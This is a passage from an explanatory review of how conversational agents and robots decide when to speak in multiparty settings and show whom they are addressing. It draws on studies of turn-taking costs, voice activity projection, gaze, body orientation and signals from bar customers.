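The second step crudely treats anyone who stops speaking as having released the floor. In one recorded game, a player repeated the quizmaster's question to himself while thinking. The system inferred that he was asking his partner and turned the avatar's face to her. The model can represent someone who holds the floor in silence, but the rules could not detect this. The mistake did little harm because his partner answered anyway.

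### How long to wait

The length of the wait depends on what has just happened. Bohus and Horvitz, in *Multiparty Turn Taking in Situated Dialog*, give the rules that the quizmaster used, published in 2011:

- If a player releases the floor to another player and nobody takes it, the system waits 3.5 seconds and then speaks.
- If players interrupt one of its questions to talk to each other, it waits only 0.5 seconds, so that it can finish the question in the first gap.
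- If they talk over it again when it tries, it goes back to waiting 3.5 seconds.
- After a third conflict in a row, it waits 20 seconds.

One of the games illustrates the half-second rule. The avatar has just begun a question when one player says "sorry" to the other, who replies "that's okay". Players may interrupt questions, so the avatar stops and releases the floor. The speech detector joins the two remarks into one utterance. The system attributes it to the first player, speaking to the second, so it gives the second player a chance to reply. Nobody speaks for half a second, so the avatar takes the floor and restarts its question, which the first player answers. The avatar would have waited longer if the players had continued chatting.

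The system was wrong about who had said what, but it still acted correctly because, either way, the players had been talking to each other and then stopped. An agent needs less information to decide when to speak than to follow the whole conversation.

The quizmaster handled interruptions worse when it was explaining an answer, because the rules did not let players interrupt explanations. Over the whole study, it detected speech during its own turns 1,399 times and kept talking in 92% of those cases. Some of this speech was only laughter or a remark that overlapped the quizmaster's last word, but often the players were discussing the answer. To do better, a system has to distinguish an attempt to take the floor from a brief "oh, okay", and do so within moments of the first sound.

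### What the errors cost

Bohus and Horvitz recruited 60 people in pairs who knew each other and brought two pairs to each session. Every possible group of two or three from the four people played one game, for 150 games in all. The researchers left out seven games because the microphones had picked up too much of the avatar's voice. The other 143 contained 4,379 detected utterances.

Only 72% of the detected segments contained speech from a single person. Another 26% combined speech from several people, and 2% were noise, usually the avatar's own voice.

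After 3,265 of the utterances, the system had to decide whether a player had released the floor to it. It was wrong 18% of the time. In 305 cases it wrongly concluded that it had the floor, which can lead to a false intervention, where the agent speaks when it should have stayed silent. In 277 cases it failed to notice that a player had released the floor to it, which leads to a missed intervention, where the agent stays silent when it should have spoken. Players also reported both problems about equally. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), their average rating was 3.2 for how often the avatar interrupted at the wrong time and 3.0 for how often it waited too long.

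These error rates come from a speech detector and hand-written rules that are more than fifteen years old, so they don't show how often a current system would go wrong. The record of what each kind of error led to and how much it bothered people is still useful.

To measure that, Bohus and Horvitz asked nine colleagues to watch recordings of nine games. The viewers marked each turn-taking error they noticed and rated it from 0 (no error) to 5 (worst error). In this table, a collision means that a player started speaking before the avatar had been talking for 0.3 seconds.

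| Error | What happened next | Cases | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly took the floor | Avatar spoke, no collision | 141 | 0.42 |
| | Avatar spoke and collided with a player | 101 | 1.76 |
| | Avatar only looked at another player with raised eyebrows | 63 | 0.00 |
| Missed a release | Avatar spoke late, no collision | 37 | 2.58 |
| | Avatar spoke late and collided with a player | 22 | 1.83 |
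| | Somebody else spoke first | 218 | 0.85 |

The viewers minded an unwanted remark from the avatar much less than a long silence after somebody had spoken to it. They minded the remark four times as much when it overlapped with a player's speech. They never penalised the avatar for wrongly taking the floor and then passing it on with a look, so a silent gesture is a low-risk choice for an agent that is unsure. They did penalise the gesture when the player had been talking to the avatar, with a rating of 0.42, because it fails if the other player doesn't understand it.

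With only nine games and nine viewers, the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, it is hard to see why a late remark should be less annoying when it overlaps with a player's speech.

### A threshold for speaking

These costs can be turned into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the speaker was addressing the agent and expects it to answer. Let C_intrude be the cost of a false intervention and C_miss the cost of a missed one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the agent speaks, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If it stays silent, it makes a mistake with probability *p*. The expected costs are therefore:

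- speaking: (1 − *p*) × C_intrude
- staying silent: *p* × C_miss

Speaking is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which is when

*p* > C_intrude / (C_intrude + C_miss)

If intruding is as bad as failing to answer, the agent should speak whenever the probability that the speaker was addressing it is above 0.5. This threshold is lower if intruding is less bad, so the agent should sometimes speak even when the remark was probably for someone else.

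When there is no collision, the penalty is 0.42 for an intrusion and 2.58 for a late reply. The agent should therefore speak when the probability that a remark is meant for it exceeds 0.42 / (0.42 + 2.58), or 0.14, so it should answer a remark that has a one-in-five chance of being for it. If the intrusion would collide with somebody's speech, its penalty rises to 1.76 and the threshold to 0.41.

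The figure of 0.14 makes a talkative agent look better than it should, because it compares the mildest kind of spoken intrusion with the worst kind of miss. The agent can't choose which outcome it gets, so the penalties should be weighted by how often each outcome occurred. The average penalty is then 0.98 for wrongly speaking and 1.16 for a miss. The average for a miss is this low because in 218 of the 277 cases another player spoke before the silence became awkward. These averages give a threshold of 0.46, close to even odds. When several people are present, somebody will often fill the gap the agent leaves, so silence is safer than it would be with one person.

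This calculation is an illustration, and its thresholds are not recommended settings. Bohus and Horvitz point out that their avatar was running the game, so people may have forgiven an uninvited remark from it more easily than they would elsewhere. If Katsu and Mari are quietly discussing whether they can afford the restaurant, a remark from the robot could be far worse than a slow answer. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. At an emergency help point, where a missed request could be dangerous, the threshold should be very low.

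The rule also requires *p* to be calibrated, meaning that when a detector gives a probability of 0.3, the speaker should have been addressing the agent in about 30% of such cases. A language model that returns only a name gives the agent no probability to compare with the threshold.

### Deciding again every tenth of a second

Besides speaking now or never speaking, the agent can wait a moment to see whether anyone else starts. A single threshold leaves out this third option, which Bohus and Horvitz (2011) built into their policy in *Decisions about Turns in Multiparty Conversation*.

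Each time somebody stops speaking, the system considers every moment at which it could start, in steps of a tenth of a second up to 3.5 seconds. For each starting time *t*, it calculates

expected cost(*t*) = Σ Pr(outcome | start at *t*, evidence so far) × cost(outcome)

The sum covers three outcomes: the system gets the floor, somebody else gets it first, or both start at once. If the sum is lowest for starting now, the system speaks. Otherwise it waits a tenth of a second and recalculates, taking into account whether it has heard anyone in that time.

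Bohus and Horvitz fitted curves to the viewers' ratings to show how the harm done by staying silent or by speaking changes with time. When a player has released the floor to the system, every moment of silence makes things worse. When the player was talking to someone else, taking the floor at once does harm, but that harm falls towards zero as the silence goes on and it becomes clear that nobody is going to answer. The ratings came mostly from replies made either immediately or after about 3.5 seconds, so the middle of each curve is partly guesswork.

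The calculation also accounts for the system's delays. The quizmaster needed about 0.7 seconds to detect that someone had started or stopped speaking, and another 0.15 seconds to produce sound. It could therefore start talking when a player was already half a second into a sentence, because it had not yet detected the player's speech.

In one recorded game, a player paused, and the system took the floor to be free and spoke. The player had already resumed, so both spoke at once, at an estimated cost of 1.78. The newer policy put the probability that the player had released the floor to the system at 0.6. That is above the thresholds of 0.14, 0.41 and 0.46, so the simple rule would have made the same mistake. The newer policy calculated that the best time to start was 1.2 seconds away, so it would have waited, detected the player's speech after 0.6 seconds and stayed silent, at a cost of 0.04.

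In another game, a player released the floor to the system, but the system did not detect this and was still waiting when someone else spoke 2.2 seconds later, at an estimated cost of 1.09. The newer policy estimated a 0.76 probability that the player had released the floor to the system. It first planned to speak after 0.8 seconds, but postponed this as it recalculated and would have spoken at 1.5 seconds, at a cost of 0.22.

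To compare policies more widely, Bohus and Horvitz replayed the roughly one third of their recorded data in which they could tell what a different decision would have led to. The original rules had an average cost of 0.43. Replacing the hand-written guess about who was being addressed with a trained model lowered this to 0.29, and adding the new decision policy lowered it to 0.21. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from better addressee detection. Nobody played against the new version in this comparison, and players might have reacted differently to an avatar with different timing.

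### Predicting the end of a turn

Even when the quizmaster was right to speak, it collided with a player 10% of the time. These cases made up more than half of the collisions at the start of its turns. Bohus and Horvitz suspect that its slowness partly caused them, because players took the pause as a sign that it was not going to answer. People usually leave gaps of about 0.2 seconds between turns. A system that waits for silence before preparing a reply can't respond that quickly, and shortening the wait would make it interrupt people who have only paused for breath. It therefore needs to predict when a turn will end.

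In voice activity projection, a widely used method, a neural network processes the audio of a conversation and continuously predicts who will be speaking over the next moments. It learns from recordings labelled only with when each person was talking, so nobody has to mark turns or interruptions by hand. The usual version for two people divides the next two seconds into four intervals, and each person is either speaking or not in each one. That makes eight yes-or-no values, or 2⁸ = 256 possible futures, and the model gives each future a probability.

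With four intervals per person, each additional person multiplies the number of possible futures by 16, so three people have 4,096 and four have 65,536. *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to three people with a model that takes in twenty seconds of sound and predicts only the next 0.6 seconds, in intervals of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. This leaves 2⁶ = 64 futures. In one of them, Mari speaks only in the second interval, while Katsu and the robot stay silent throughout.

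They trained the model on less than five hours of Japanese conversation and tested whether it could predict the next speaker during silences. In free discussions it was right 62.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for always guessing that the last speaker would continue. In conversations where one person talked and two listened, it was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the same guess. The second score is higher mostly because the task was easier, since the model beat guessing by between six and seven percentage points in both. The test also used predictions from the last 0.6 seconds before the next speaker began, and a live system can't tell when that period has started. Each person wore a microphone, which visitors to an information booth would not.

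*MuVAP* (Qi and Skantze, 2026) needs only one microphone and one camera. It tracks two roles instead of individual people: whoever has talked most in the last two seconds, and whoever else is likely to talk most in the next two. The number of possible states is therefore the same for any group size. A second part of the model links these predictions to the faces in view. The model can take up to two seconds to recognise that somebody new has the floor, which is a long time when the gaps between turns last a fifth of a second.

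For a later benchmark, Qi and Skantze (2026), in *AVCC*, compared MuVAP with 154 people. Each person watched clips of online conversations, up to ten seconds long. Each clip stopped when a speaker fell silent, and the person chose who would speak next. Across 1,730 such moments, the average person was right 64.0% of the time about whether the speaker would change, and MuVAP was right 67.9% of the time. A version of MuVAP that used only sound was right 66.5% of the time, so video added little to this judgement.

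Predicting who would speak next was harder with three speakers than with two. People's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 57.0%, and MuVAP's fell from 67.5% to 59.4%. The third speaker made it no harder to predict whether the turn would change.

MuVAP did better than people overall, but it was worse at recognising when a speaker was only pausing. It recognised 77.0% of the changes of speaker but only 58.7% of the pauses after which the same person went on, while people were right about 64% of the time in both cases. A robot that started to speak whenever MuVAP predicted a change would have interrupted the speaker in about four in ten of these pauses.

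These tests also tell the model which moments to judge. *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction* (Patamia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that helps, using online recordings such as debates, interviews and panel discussions. When told which moments to judge, the system identified changes of floor with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect. When it had to find the changes itself, to within half a second, the score fell to 0.552. It found 57% of the changes, and 54% of its detections were right. A detector that treated silence as a change of floor scored 0.196. The paper's system used a little of the sound that followed each moment, so a live agent would have less information.

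### What prediction leaves undecided

A predictor of this kind learns who usually speaks next, not whether the agent may speak. After Katsu says "ten minutes?", a good model will predict that he will stop and someone else will start. It would predict much the same if he had asked the robot. MuVAP selects among the faces the camera can see, which would not include the robot's own. Bohus and Horvitz made the general point in 2011 that even with perfect predictions of when each turn ends, a system among several people could not assume the next turn was its own. Patamia and colleagues also treat deciding when an artificial participant should intervene as a separate problem.

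Recent robots have been designed to keep that problem small. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two demonstrations at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka that used voice activity projection. In one, an android called ERICA talked with two seated visitors while the model continuously predicted whether ERICA should take the turn from the current speaker. The model needed a clean sound channel for each visitor, so the researchers aimed a microphone array at the two seats. ERICA also asked each visitor in turn to be the main speaker for about a minute, which made it clear for much of the conversation whom it should respond to.

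In the other demonstration, a small robot called Teleco supported a remote operator who was chatting with a visitor through a second robot. The operator pressed a button when they wanted Teleco to contribute, and Teleco then waited until its software found a suitable moment to speak.

Systems still struggle to decide when to speak without a person or a script to decide for them. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) found that voice agents in a four-party game were close to chance at choosing between speech and silence. This failure has more to do with how language models handle several speakers than with timing.

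Turns that are open to anyone remain difficult even for an agent with good timing and reliable addressee detection. If Katsu remarks to nobody in particular that the mall is busy today, anybody may respond, and Qi and Skantze consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to predict who will. The threshold doesn't help, because it is based on the chance that the speaker expects the agent to answer, and Katsu doesn't expect anyone to answer. The agent has to judge whether its remark is worth taking a turn that Mari might have wanted. It could apply the 3.5-second rule again and give people the first chance to speak, but in a lively group it would then hardly speak at all.

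## Showing who is being addressed

When the robot does speak, its listeners have to work out whom it is talking to. If it asks "Do you eat pork?" and neither Katsu nor Mari can tell which of them it means, they may both answer, or each may wait for the other. The robot can show whom it means by turning its eyes, head or body towards them, by saying "you" or a name, or by a gesture such as raising its eyebrows. Researchers have tested gaze more than any other signal. In one experiment people followed it almost perfectly, but in another, gaze did not affect who answered the agent's quiz questions.

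### Giving people roles by looking at them

Mutlu and colleagues, who wrote the scene at the information booth, tested whether their robot Robovie could use gaze alone to treat one person as an addressee and another as a bystander or overhearer. To find out where a human speaker looks, they hired four groups of three men, had each group talk in three arrangements, and analysed the group that talked most fluently. The table shows how that group's speaker divided his gaze.

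| Listeners | At addressees | At the bystander | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One addressee and an overhearer | 74% | – | 26% |
| One addressee and a bystander | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Two addressees | 71% | – | 29% |

His glances at the bystander lasted 0.77 seconds on average, about half as long as his looks at the addressee.

Some of a speaker's gaze at an addressee went to the torso rather than the face. *Who, Me?* (Pejsa, Gleicher and Mutlu, 2017) gives a finer breakdown based on a longer account of the research, *Conversational gaze mechanisms for humanlike robots* (Mutlu, Kanda and colleagues, 2012). A speaker with one addressee spent 26% of the time looking at that person's face and 48% looking at their torso. With two addressees, each face received about 27% and each torso 8%. The first addressee therefore lost almost no eye contact when a second one joined. Pejsa and colleagues suggest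 that speakers look away from a face partly to keep eye contact from becoming too intimate, and that looking at another listener serves the same purpose.

The speaker looked at both the addressee and the bystander as he greeted them, then turned to the addressee and away from the bystander. At the end of each of his turns, he looked only at addressees. When he had two addressees, he looked from one to the other until one spoke, and then talked mainly with that person. He switched to the other man if that man broke in or answered a question meant for both, or if the topic changed.

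Mutlu and colleagues programmed the robot Robovie to show whom it was addressing through its gaze. It gave addressees between 71% and 76% of its gaze and a bystander 8%, in short glances. It greeted the bystander and said goodbye to him, but never offered him a turn to speak in between. It never looked at an overhearer, even during the greetings.

In the experiment, 72 students in 36 pairs sat down with the robot Robovie, which played a travel agent. It asked their names, let them choose between Spain and Turkey, and described the trip. It also asked questions, such as whether they knew that the world's first coffee shop had opened in Istanbul. In one condition, the robot treated both students as addressees. In the other two, it treated one as an addressee and the other as either a bystander or an overhearer. The script was the same in all three conditions, so the students could learn their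 roles only from the robot's gaze.

The robot offered 311 turns by looking at someone, and the person it looked at took 302 of them (97%). In three of the other nine cases, the student had not realised that the robot was asking a question. In the remaining six, the addressee understood that it was his turn but passed it to the student whom the robot was ignoring. These six came from three conversations in which the addressee seemed uncomfortable with how the robot was treating his partner. Overhearers spoke only when an addressee passed them a turn, and bystanders took about one turn each, during the greetings.

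Overhearers also liked the robot less than addressees and bystanders did, and they felt more ignored. Bystanders liked it about as much as addressees did, although it had hardly spoken to them. A greeting and a few glances may therefore be enough to keep someone like Yukio well disposed towards the robot while he waits, though the difference between bystanders and overhearers was only just statistically significant. The glances did not make bystanders feel included, since addressees felt more strongly that they belonged to a group than either bystanders or overhearers did.

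The students' roles made no significant difference to how much they remembered. Addressees correctly answered an average of 3.17 out of eight questions about the trip, bystanders 3.83 and overhearers 2.75. Addressees reported paying more attention, but the others had evidently been listening too.

The 97% comes from an easy setting. All the students were Japanese men aged 18 to 24, and the gaze figures came from one man in one group. Robovie did not recognise speech; an experimenter started each of its turns from a set of prepared lines, so it never misheard anyone or spoke too soon. It also did most of the talking and let others speak only at scripted points. Mutlu and colleagues acknowledge that a freer conversation might have gone differently.

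### Where the quizmaster looked

The quiz games at Microsoft Research were a harder test, because the players had reason to talk to each other and the avatar had no operator. In *Facilitating Multiparty Dialog with Gaze, Gesture, and Speech* (2010), Bohus and Horvitz described how the avatar directed its gaze as it held or released the floor, and measured whether this influenced who spoke next.

When the avatar began a turn by referring back to what had gone before, it looked away from everyone. It turned to its addressees for the part that was new. If it was speaking to one person, it looked at that person until it finished and kept looking while it waited for a reply. If it was speaking to several, it followed these rules:

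- Look at one addressee for 0.3 to 0.6 seconds.
- Look at each of the others for 0.7 to 1.1 seconds.
- Return to the first for 4 to 6 seconds, then start another round.
- Do not move the eyes during the last 0.4 seconds of speech.
- After finishing, look at one addressee for 3 to 5 seconds, and turn to another if nobody has started to speak.

Suppose the robot at the booth followed these rules while asking Katsu and Mari whether they would like somewhere quiet or somewhere near the cinema. The question takes six seconds and all of it is new. Using the middle of each range, the robot would look at them as follows:

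| Time (seconds) | The robot looks at | What it is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.45 | Katsu | Making first contact |
| 0.45–1.35 | Mari | Including the other addressee |
| 1.35–6.0 | Katsu | Finishing the question |
| 6.0–10.0 | Katsu or Mari | Waiting for an answer |
| From 10.0 | The other one | Offering the turn again |

The robot makes eye contact with both people, but for 5.1 seconds with Katsu and only 0.9 with Mari. It is also looking at Katsu when it stops speaking, which in human conversation would make him more likely to answer. Different durations drawn from the ranges would change this a little. If the long look lasted only four seconds, it would end at 5.35 seconds, leaving the robot a quarter of a second to begin another round before its eyes had to stay still. To treat two people equally, an agent would need to vary which person it addresses first or shorten the long look.

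The avatar also responded to where the players were looking. If it was waiting for either of two players to speak, and the player it was looking at turned to the other player, the avatar did too. When it needed to keep the floor without speaking, for instance while waiting for another program to supply an answer, it avoided everyone's eyes.

### Who answered first

Bohus and Horvitz counted how often the first person to speak after the avatar released the floor was the one it was looking at. The analysis covered quiz questions and confirmations from 148 of the 150 games. In a confirmation, the avatar either asked another player to agree with an answer ("Is that correct?") or, if it was unsure what it had heard, checked with the player who had given the answer ("Beethoven, right?").

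| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 33% |
| All utterances | 66.3% | 47.2% |
| Quiz questions | 49.0% | 34.2% |
| Confirmations | 81.7% | 58.5% |

The avatar's gaze had no visible effect on who answered quiz questions. The avatar addressed about half of the questions to everyone, looking at each player in turn, but the scores were no better for questions it addressed to a single player. Bohus and Horvitz had told the players to cooperate, so it was reasonable for whoever knew the answer to give it. When people think a question is for the whole group, looking at one of them doesn't seem to change their minds.

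A confirmation concerns one person's opinion or words, so the others have a reason to let that person answer. This also makes the scores for confirmations hard to interpret. If a player has just answered and the avatar asks for a second opinion, the obvious person to give it in a two-player game is the other player, wherever the avatar is looking. In a three-player game, if the last speaker stays silent, an avatar whose gaze had no effect would still score 50%. When the avatar turned to somebody other than the last speaker in three-player games, it scored 63.0%, which is well above 33% but closer to 50%.

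The avatar still had some influence over who responded first. In two-player games, the last speaker responded first 74.5% of the time when the avatar asked that player to confirm, but only 16.1% of the time when it asked the other player. The players were therefore not simply taking turns. The avatar's wording usually differed between the two cases, so the change reflects its words as well as its gaze.

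In one recorded exchange, the wrong player answers the avatar's request for confirmation. The avatar has asked what sign Arab hospitals use in place of a red cross, and a player suggests a solid blue circle. The avatar turns to the other player and asks, "Is that correct?", but its words don't specify who should answer. The first player, apparently having second thoughts, says "No".

Two additions to the look had smaller effects:

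| How the avatar asked for confirmation | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Without "you" ("Is that correct?") | 77.0% | 53.0% |
| With "you" ("Do you agree with that?") | 85.2% | 61.9% |
| Asking for agreement in words | 86.2% | 62.7% |
| Asking for agreement by raising its eyebrows | 78.6% | 58.1% |

Saying "you" seems to help when the avatar looks at the player it means. However, the avatar used "you" more often when it was turning to a new speaker, and that turn would raise the score with or without the word. When Bohus and Horvitz fitted a model that included both factors and several others, the effect of "you" narrowly missed statistical significance.

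When the avatar looked at the second player and raised its eyebrows after the first had answered, the second player usually replied, even though the avatar had not spoken. Spoken prompts scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A robot could use the same gesture to ask Mari whether she agrees with Katsu's choice of restaurant without interrupting the couple. However, the quiz players had been through the same routine several times and knew what the gesture meant. Someone new to the booth might wonder why the robot was raising its eyebrows.

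The avatar's gaze also had less influence as time passed. The longer the silence after the avatar finished speaking, the less likely the person it was looking at was to speak first. Other players presumably saw that this person wasn't taking the turn and stepped in.

### Why Robovie did better than the quizmaster

Robovie's 97% and the quizmaster's 66.3% measure different things. Mutlu and colleagues counted how often a student took the turn that the robot had offered. Bohus and Horvitz looked at who spoke first, even if that person was talking to another player. The person the avatar was looking at made 74.6% of the first remarks addressed to the avatar with two players, and 53.4% with three. For first remarks addressed to another player, the figures were 46.0% and 32.8%, about what chance would give. Part of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from players conferring, which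 Robovie's students had little reason to do.

The students also had less need to watch the robot. In two of the three conditions, Robovie put every question to the same man for an average of seven and a half minutes, so after the first few questions both students could have predicted who would get the next one. The quizmaster chose its addressees at random, so participants could not learn a pattern that would help them interpret its gaze.

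The tasks also mattered, because nobody gained anything by answering the travel agent on someone else's behalf, while a quiz player who knew the answer could help the whole team. A conversation at the booth would include both kinds of question. If the robot asks Mari how spicy she likes her food, Katsu can't easily answer for her, but either of them can say how far they want to walk.

Finally, Robovie has a physical head that turns in the same room as its listeners, while the quizmaster was a face on a flat screen. A flat screen makes it harder for a group to see whom the agent is looking at.

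### A face on a flat screen

The *Mona Lisa* seems to look at you wherever you stand in the room. Al Moubayed, Edlund and Beskow (2012), in *Taming Mona Lisa*, explain that viewers treat a picture as a window onto a separate space and interpret it as if they were standing directly in front of it. Eyes that look straight out of the picture therefore seem to look at every viewer, while eyes that look to the left seem to every viewer to be looking to that viewer's left. For the same reason, an avatar on a flat screen can make eye contact with everyone in a group or with no one, but not with just one person.

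To test this, Al Moubayed and colleagues seated five people in an arc, each 1.8 metres from an animated face. They projected the face onto a flat board in one condition and onto a model of a human head in the other. The projected head was a forerunner of Furhat, a robot head with a projected face from the same laboratory. The animated eyes took 20 different angles while the head stayed still, and each time the five people marked which of them the face was looking at. The participants changed seats until everyone had sat in every position, which gave 1,000 judgements.

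With the flat board, people in all five seats reported eye contact when the eyes were within about seven degrees of straight ahead, and nobody did when the eyes turned further. With the model head, only one person felt that the face was looking at them in nearly every case. The angle of the eyes explained 88% of the variation in which seat people chose for the model head, and 54% for the board. People could still judge the direction on the board accurately, but only relative to themselves. Recalculating the answers as if each viewer had been sitting directly in front raised the figure for the board to 82%. With only five people, the study can't show much about how individuals differ, but the contrast between the two surfaces was very large.

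Suppose the booth has an avatar on a flat screen, with Katsu standing on the left and Mari on the right as they face it. If the avatar looks straight ahead, each of them will think it is looking at them. If it looks to the left, both will see it looking to their left, so Mari can conclude it means Katsu. To Katsu it seems to be looking past him, but since nobody is standing there, he can probably guess it means him. If a third person stands between them, Mari may think the avatar means that person, who may think it means Katsu. Al Moubayed and colleagues made a similar point about a flat-screen receptionist built by Bohus and Horvitz. Two users could have worked out whom it was addressing from the angle of its head or eyes, even if it never made eye contact with just one of them.

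A flat screen is adequate for one user, because the avatar can look straight ahead to make eye contact and look away to break it. For a group, a designer can give the agent a solid head. Virtual-reality headsets also avoid the problem, because each one draws the scene from where its wearer is standing.

Separate pictures also allow an avatar to look directly at two people at once. Mutlu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bailenson and others did this, making each of two listeners feel addressed. These listeners agreed with the speaker more than listeners who saw normal gaze did. That might suit a lecture, but if the avatar then asked a question, both listeners would have good reason to think it was their turn to answer.

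### Turning the body

People turn only their eyes to glance at a newcomer, but turn their whole body to make room for one. Pejsa and colleagues built an animated agent that used both signals. When one person approached, it turned to face them completely. When another joined, it turned its body towards the point halfway between the leftmost and rightmost members of the group. This produces the shared space that Kendon observed when people stand and talk together.

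The agent calculates how far to turn its torso as a fraction of a full turn towards the newcomer:

α = (angle from the current direction to the midpoint) / (angle from the current direction to the newcomer)

If the agent is facing Katsu and Mari arrives 60 degrees to one side, the midpoint between them is 30 degrees away. The agent turns its head the full 60 degrees to greet her, but turns its torso only 30 degrees, a fraction of 0.5. To acknowledge Yukio as a bystander, it would keep its body facing Katsu and Mari and glance at him briefly.

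Pejsa and colleagues tested the agent with 32 students. Each student joined a conversation between the agent and another character. The students believed this character was a person in a different room, but its lines were recordings. The agent asked casual questions, such as where they were from, mostly worded so that either the student or the other character could answer. For half the students, the agent turned to include them and looked at them as often as at the other character. For the rest, it kept its body facing the other character and looked at that character much more. Every student had one conversation in a virtual-reality headset and one at an ordinary monitor.

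In the headset, students took an average of 8.4 turns when the agent included them and 5.7 when it excluded them. At the monitor, the agent's behaviour made no significant difference. *Who, Me?* concludes that the signals worked in virtual reality and failed on a 2D display, but the evidence that the displays differed is weaker than this conclusion implies. A direct test of whether the effect on turns depended on the display was not significant (p = 0.147), and the same test for speaking time narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). With about 16 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect at the monitor.

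The *Mona Lisa* effect is unlikely to be the reason, because only one student was watching the monitor and the software drew the scene from that student's position in the virtual room. The monitor showed a narrower view than the headset (50 degrees compared with 110), and students had to use a mouse to look around. They may often have been unable to see the agent and the other character together, which would have made it harder to compare how the agent treated them. The headset also added depth and natural head movement, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these differences.

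In virtual reality, the excluded students still took 5.7 turns over 20 questions, while Robovie's bystanders took about one turn in a whole conversation. The agent's treatment of the students had no measurable effect on how much they liked it or felt part of the group. The speech recogniser sometimes mistook a pause for the end of a turn and cut people off, which may have discouraged them from speaking whichever way the agent was facing.

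Designers have to choose an agent's gaze and body movement together. *Towards Robot Autonomy in Group Conversations* (Vazquez, Carter and colleagues, 2017) tested two ways of directing a mobile robot's gaze and two ways of turning its body as people joined and left its group. People felt similarly included with both ways of turning, but the robot's gaze and movement each affected how people perceived the other. If the booth robot turned to make room for Mari but kept its eyes on Katsu, Mari might not realise that the movement was for her.

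Turning helps only if people can tell which way the robot is facing. Connolly, Tsoi and Vázquez (2021), in *Perceptions of Conversational Group Membership*, showed people pictures of several robots among groups of humans and asked whether each robot was in a position to take part in the conversation. The answers varied with the robot's body, and an important factor was whether it had a recognisable front. A plain cylinder can turn towards Mari without anyone noticing, so its designers would have to add something like a face or a light on one side.

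### When people are looking at something else

These signals are useless to someone who is not watching. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes*, Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten people as each played a word game with a small humanoid robot called NAO. A game master gave a clue, and the person and the robot discussed which words on a board fitted it. In one round the robot looked mainly at the person as it spoke, and in the other mainly at the board. Where the robot looked made almost no difference to how quickly people first looked at a word it had proposed. They took 1,383 milliseconds on average when it looked at them and 1,378 when it looked at the board.

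This result doesn't contradict Robovie's, because the robot here was directing attention to a word, not choosing who should speak. It also had only one partner, who always knew they were being addressed. A glance at a board does little to help someone find one word in a grid, and people had to search for words whose positions they had forgotten. Times also varied so much between cases, with standard deviations of more than a second, that a test with ten people could not have detected a modest effect.

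The recordings show that busy people spend little time looking at a robot. Even in the last fifth of their remarks, these players looked at the robot only 26.7% of the time when they were asking it to confirm something and 20.8% when they were not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of what they needed was on the board. If Katsu and Mari are studying a map of the mall, they may look at the robot's eyes just as little, and they will often miss a look meant for Mari.

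### When to use a name

A look is enough to show who is being addressed when the people involved can see it, the agent has a solid head or appears in a headset, and the question is naturally for one person to answer. If Katsu and Mari are both facing the robot, it can look at Mari and ask "How spicy do you like your food?" If Katsu answers first, it does little harm, because the robot can turn back to Mari and raise its eyebrows. Using names every time would sound strange, and asking a couple for their names just to recommend a restaurant could take longer than correcting the occasional mistake.

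The robot should use a name when it needs an answer from one particular person. Even for confirmations, someone other than the person the quizmaster was looking at spoke first about 40% of the time when there were three players. That is tolerable in a quiz, but not when the robot is asking about an allergy or whose card to charge. A name is also safer when people are looking elsewhere or when several of them share a flat screen.

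A robot should start with the name of the person it is addressing. If it asks, "Mari, are you allergic to shellfish?", Mari has time to look up, and Katsu knows at once that the question is not for him. If her name comes at the end, he may already have begun to answer. The robot should also look at her, because without a look it can be unclear whom a speaker means. Mutlu and colleagues cite Emanuel Schegloff's observation of this in a crowd of bus riders, where someone called for a person's attention without looking at them.

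An agent that expects a longer conversation can ask for names at the start, as Robovie did. If it doesn't know someone's name, it can word the question so that only one person fits, for example by asking whoever wanted the amphitheatre programme. Neither Mutlu and colleagues nor Bohus and Horvitz tested whether names work better than looks, so this advice rests mainly on studies of human conversation, which found that speakers often use a name when a look gets no response. Using a name makes it clear whom the robot is asking, but Katsu may still answer for Mari, and if the robot needs Mari's own answer, it will have to ask her again.

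## Serving one person while another waits

Katsu and Mari want the same thing from the robot, so it can help them in one conversation. Yukio has come for the amphitheatre programme, while Aiko has an unrelated question about Muji. The robot can attend properly to only one of these two at a time, so it has to defer the other. Deferring a person means making them wait while showing that the agent has noticed them and will serve them.

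### How customers ask for service

Bar staff keep customers waiting while they serve others all evening, often in places too noisy for anyone to call out an order. Loth, Huth and De Ruiter (2013) filmed customers in several German clubs to find out how staff know who wants a drink (*Automatic detection of service initiation signals used in bars*). In 105 orders, customers looked at the bartender 86 times, spoke to the bartender 10 times and gestured four times just before the bartender invited them to order. They were always at the counter or on their way to it.

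The researchers then tested whether being at the counter and looking towards it were enough on their own. They showed 31 people snapshots from the recordings and gave them three seconds to decide whether a customer was trying to get their attention.

| Customers in the snapshot | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| At the counter, looking elsewhere | 24% |
| Looking towards the bar from a distance | 27% |
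| At the counter and looking, about to order | 82% |
| At the counter and looking, but not ordering | 84% |

People at the counter who were looking at the bar were taken for customers even when they didn't want anything. Loth and colleagues conclude that these two signals are each necessary and together sufficient. "Necessary" is a little strong, since about a quarter of the answers were "yes" when only one signal was present.

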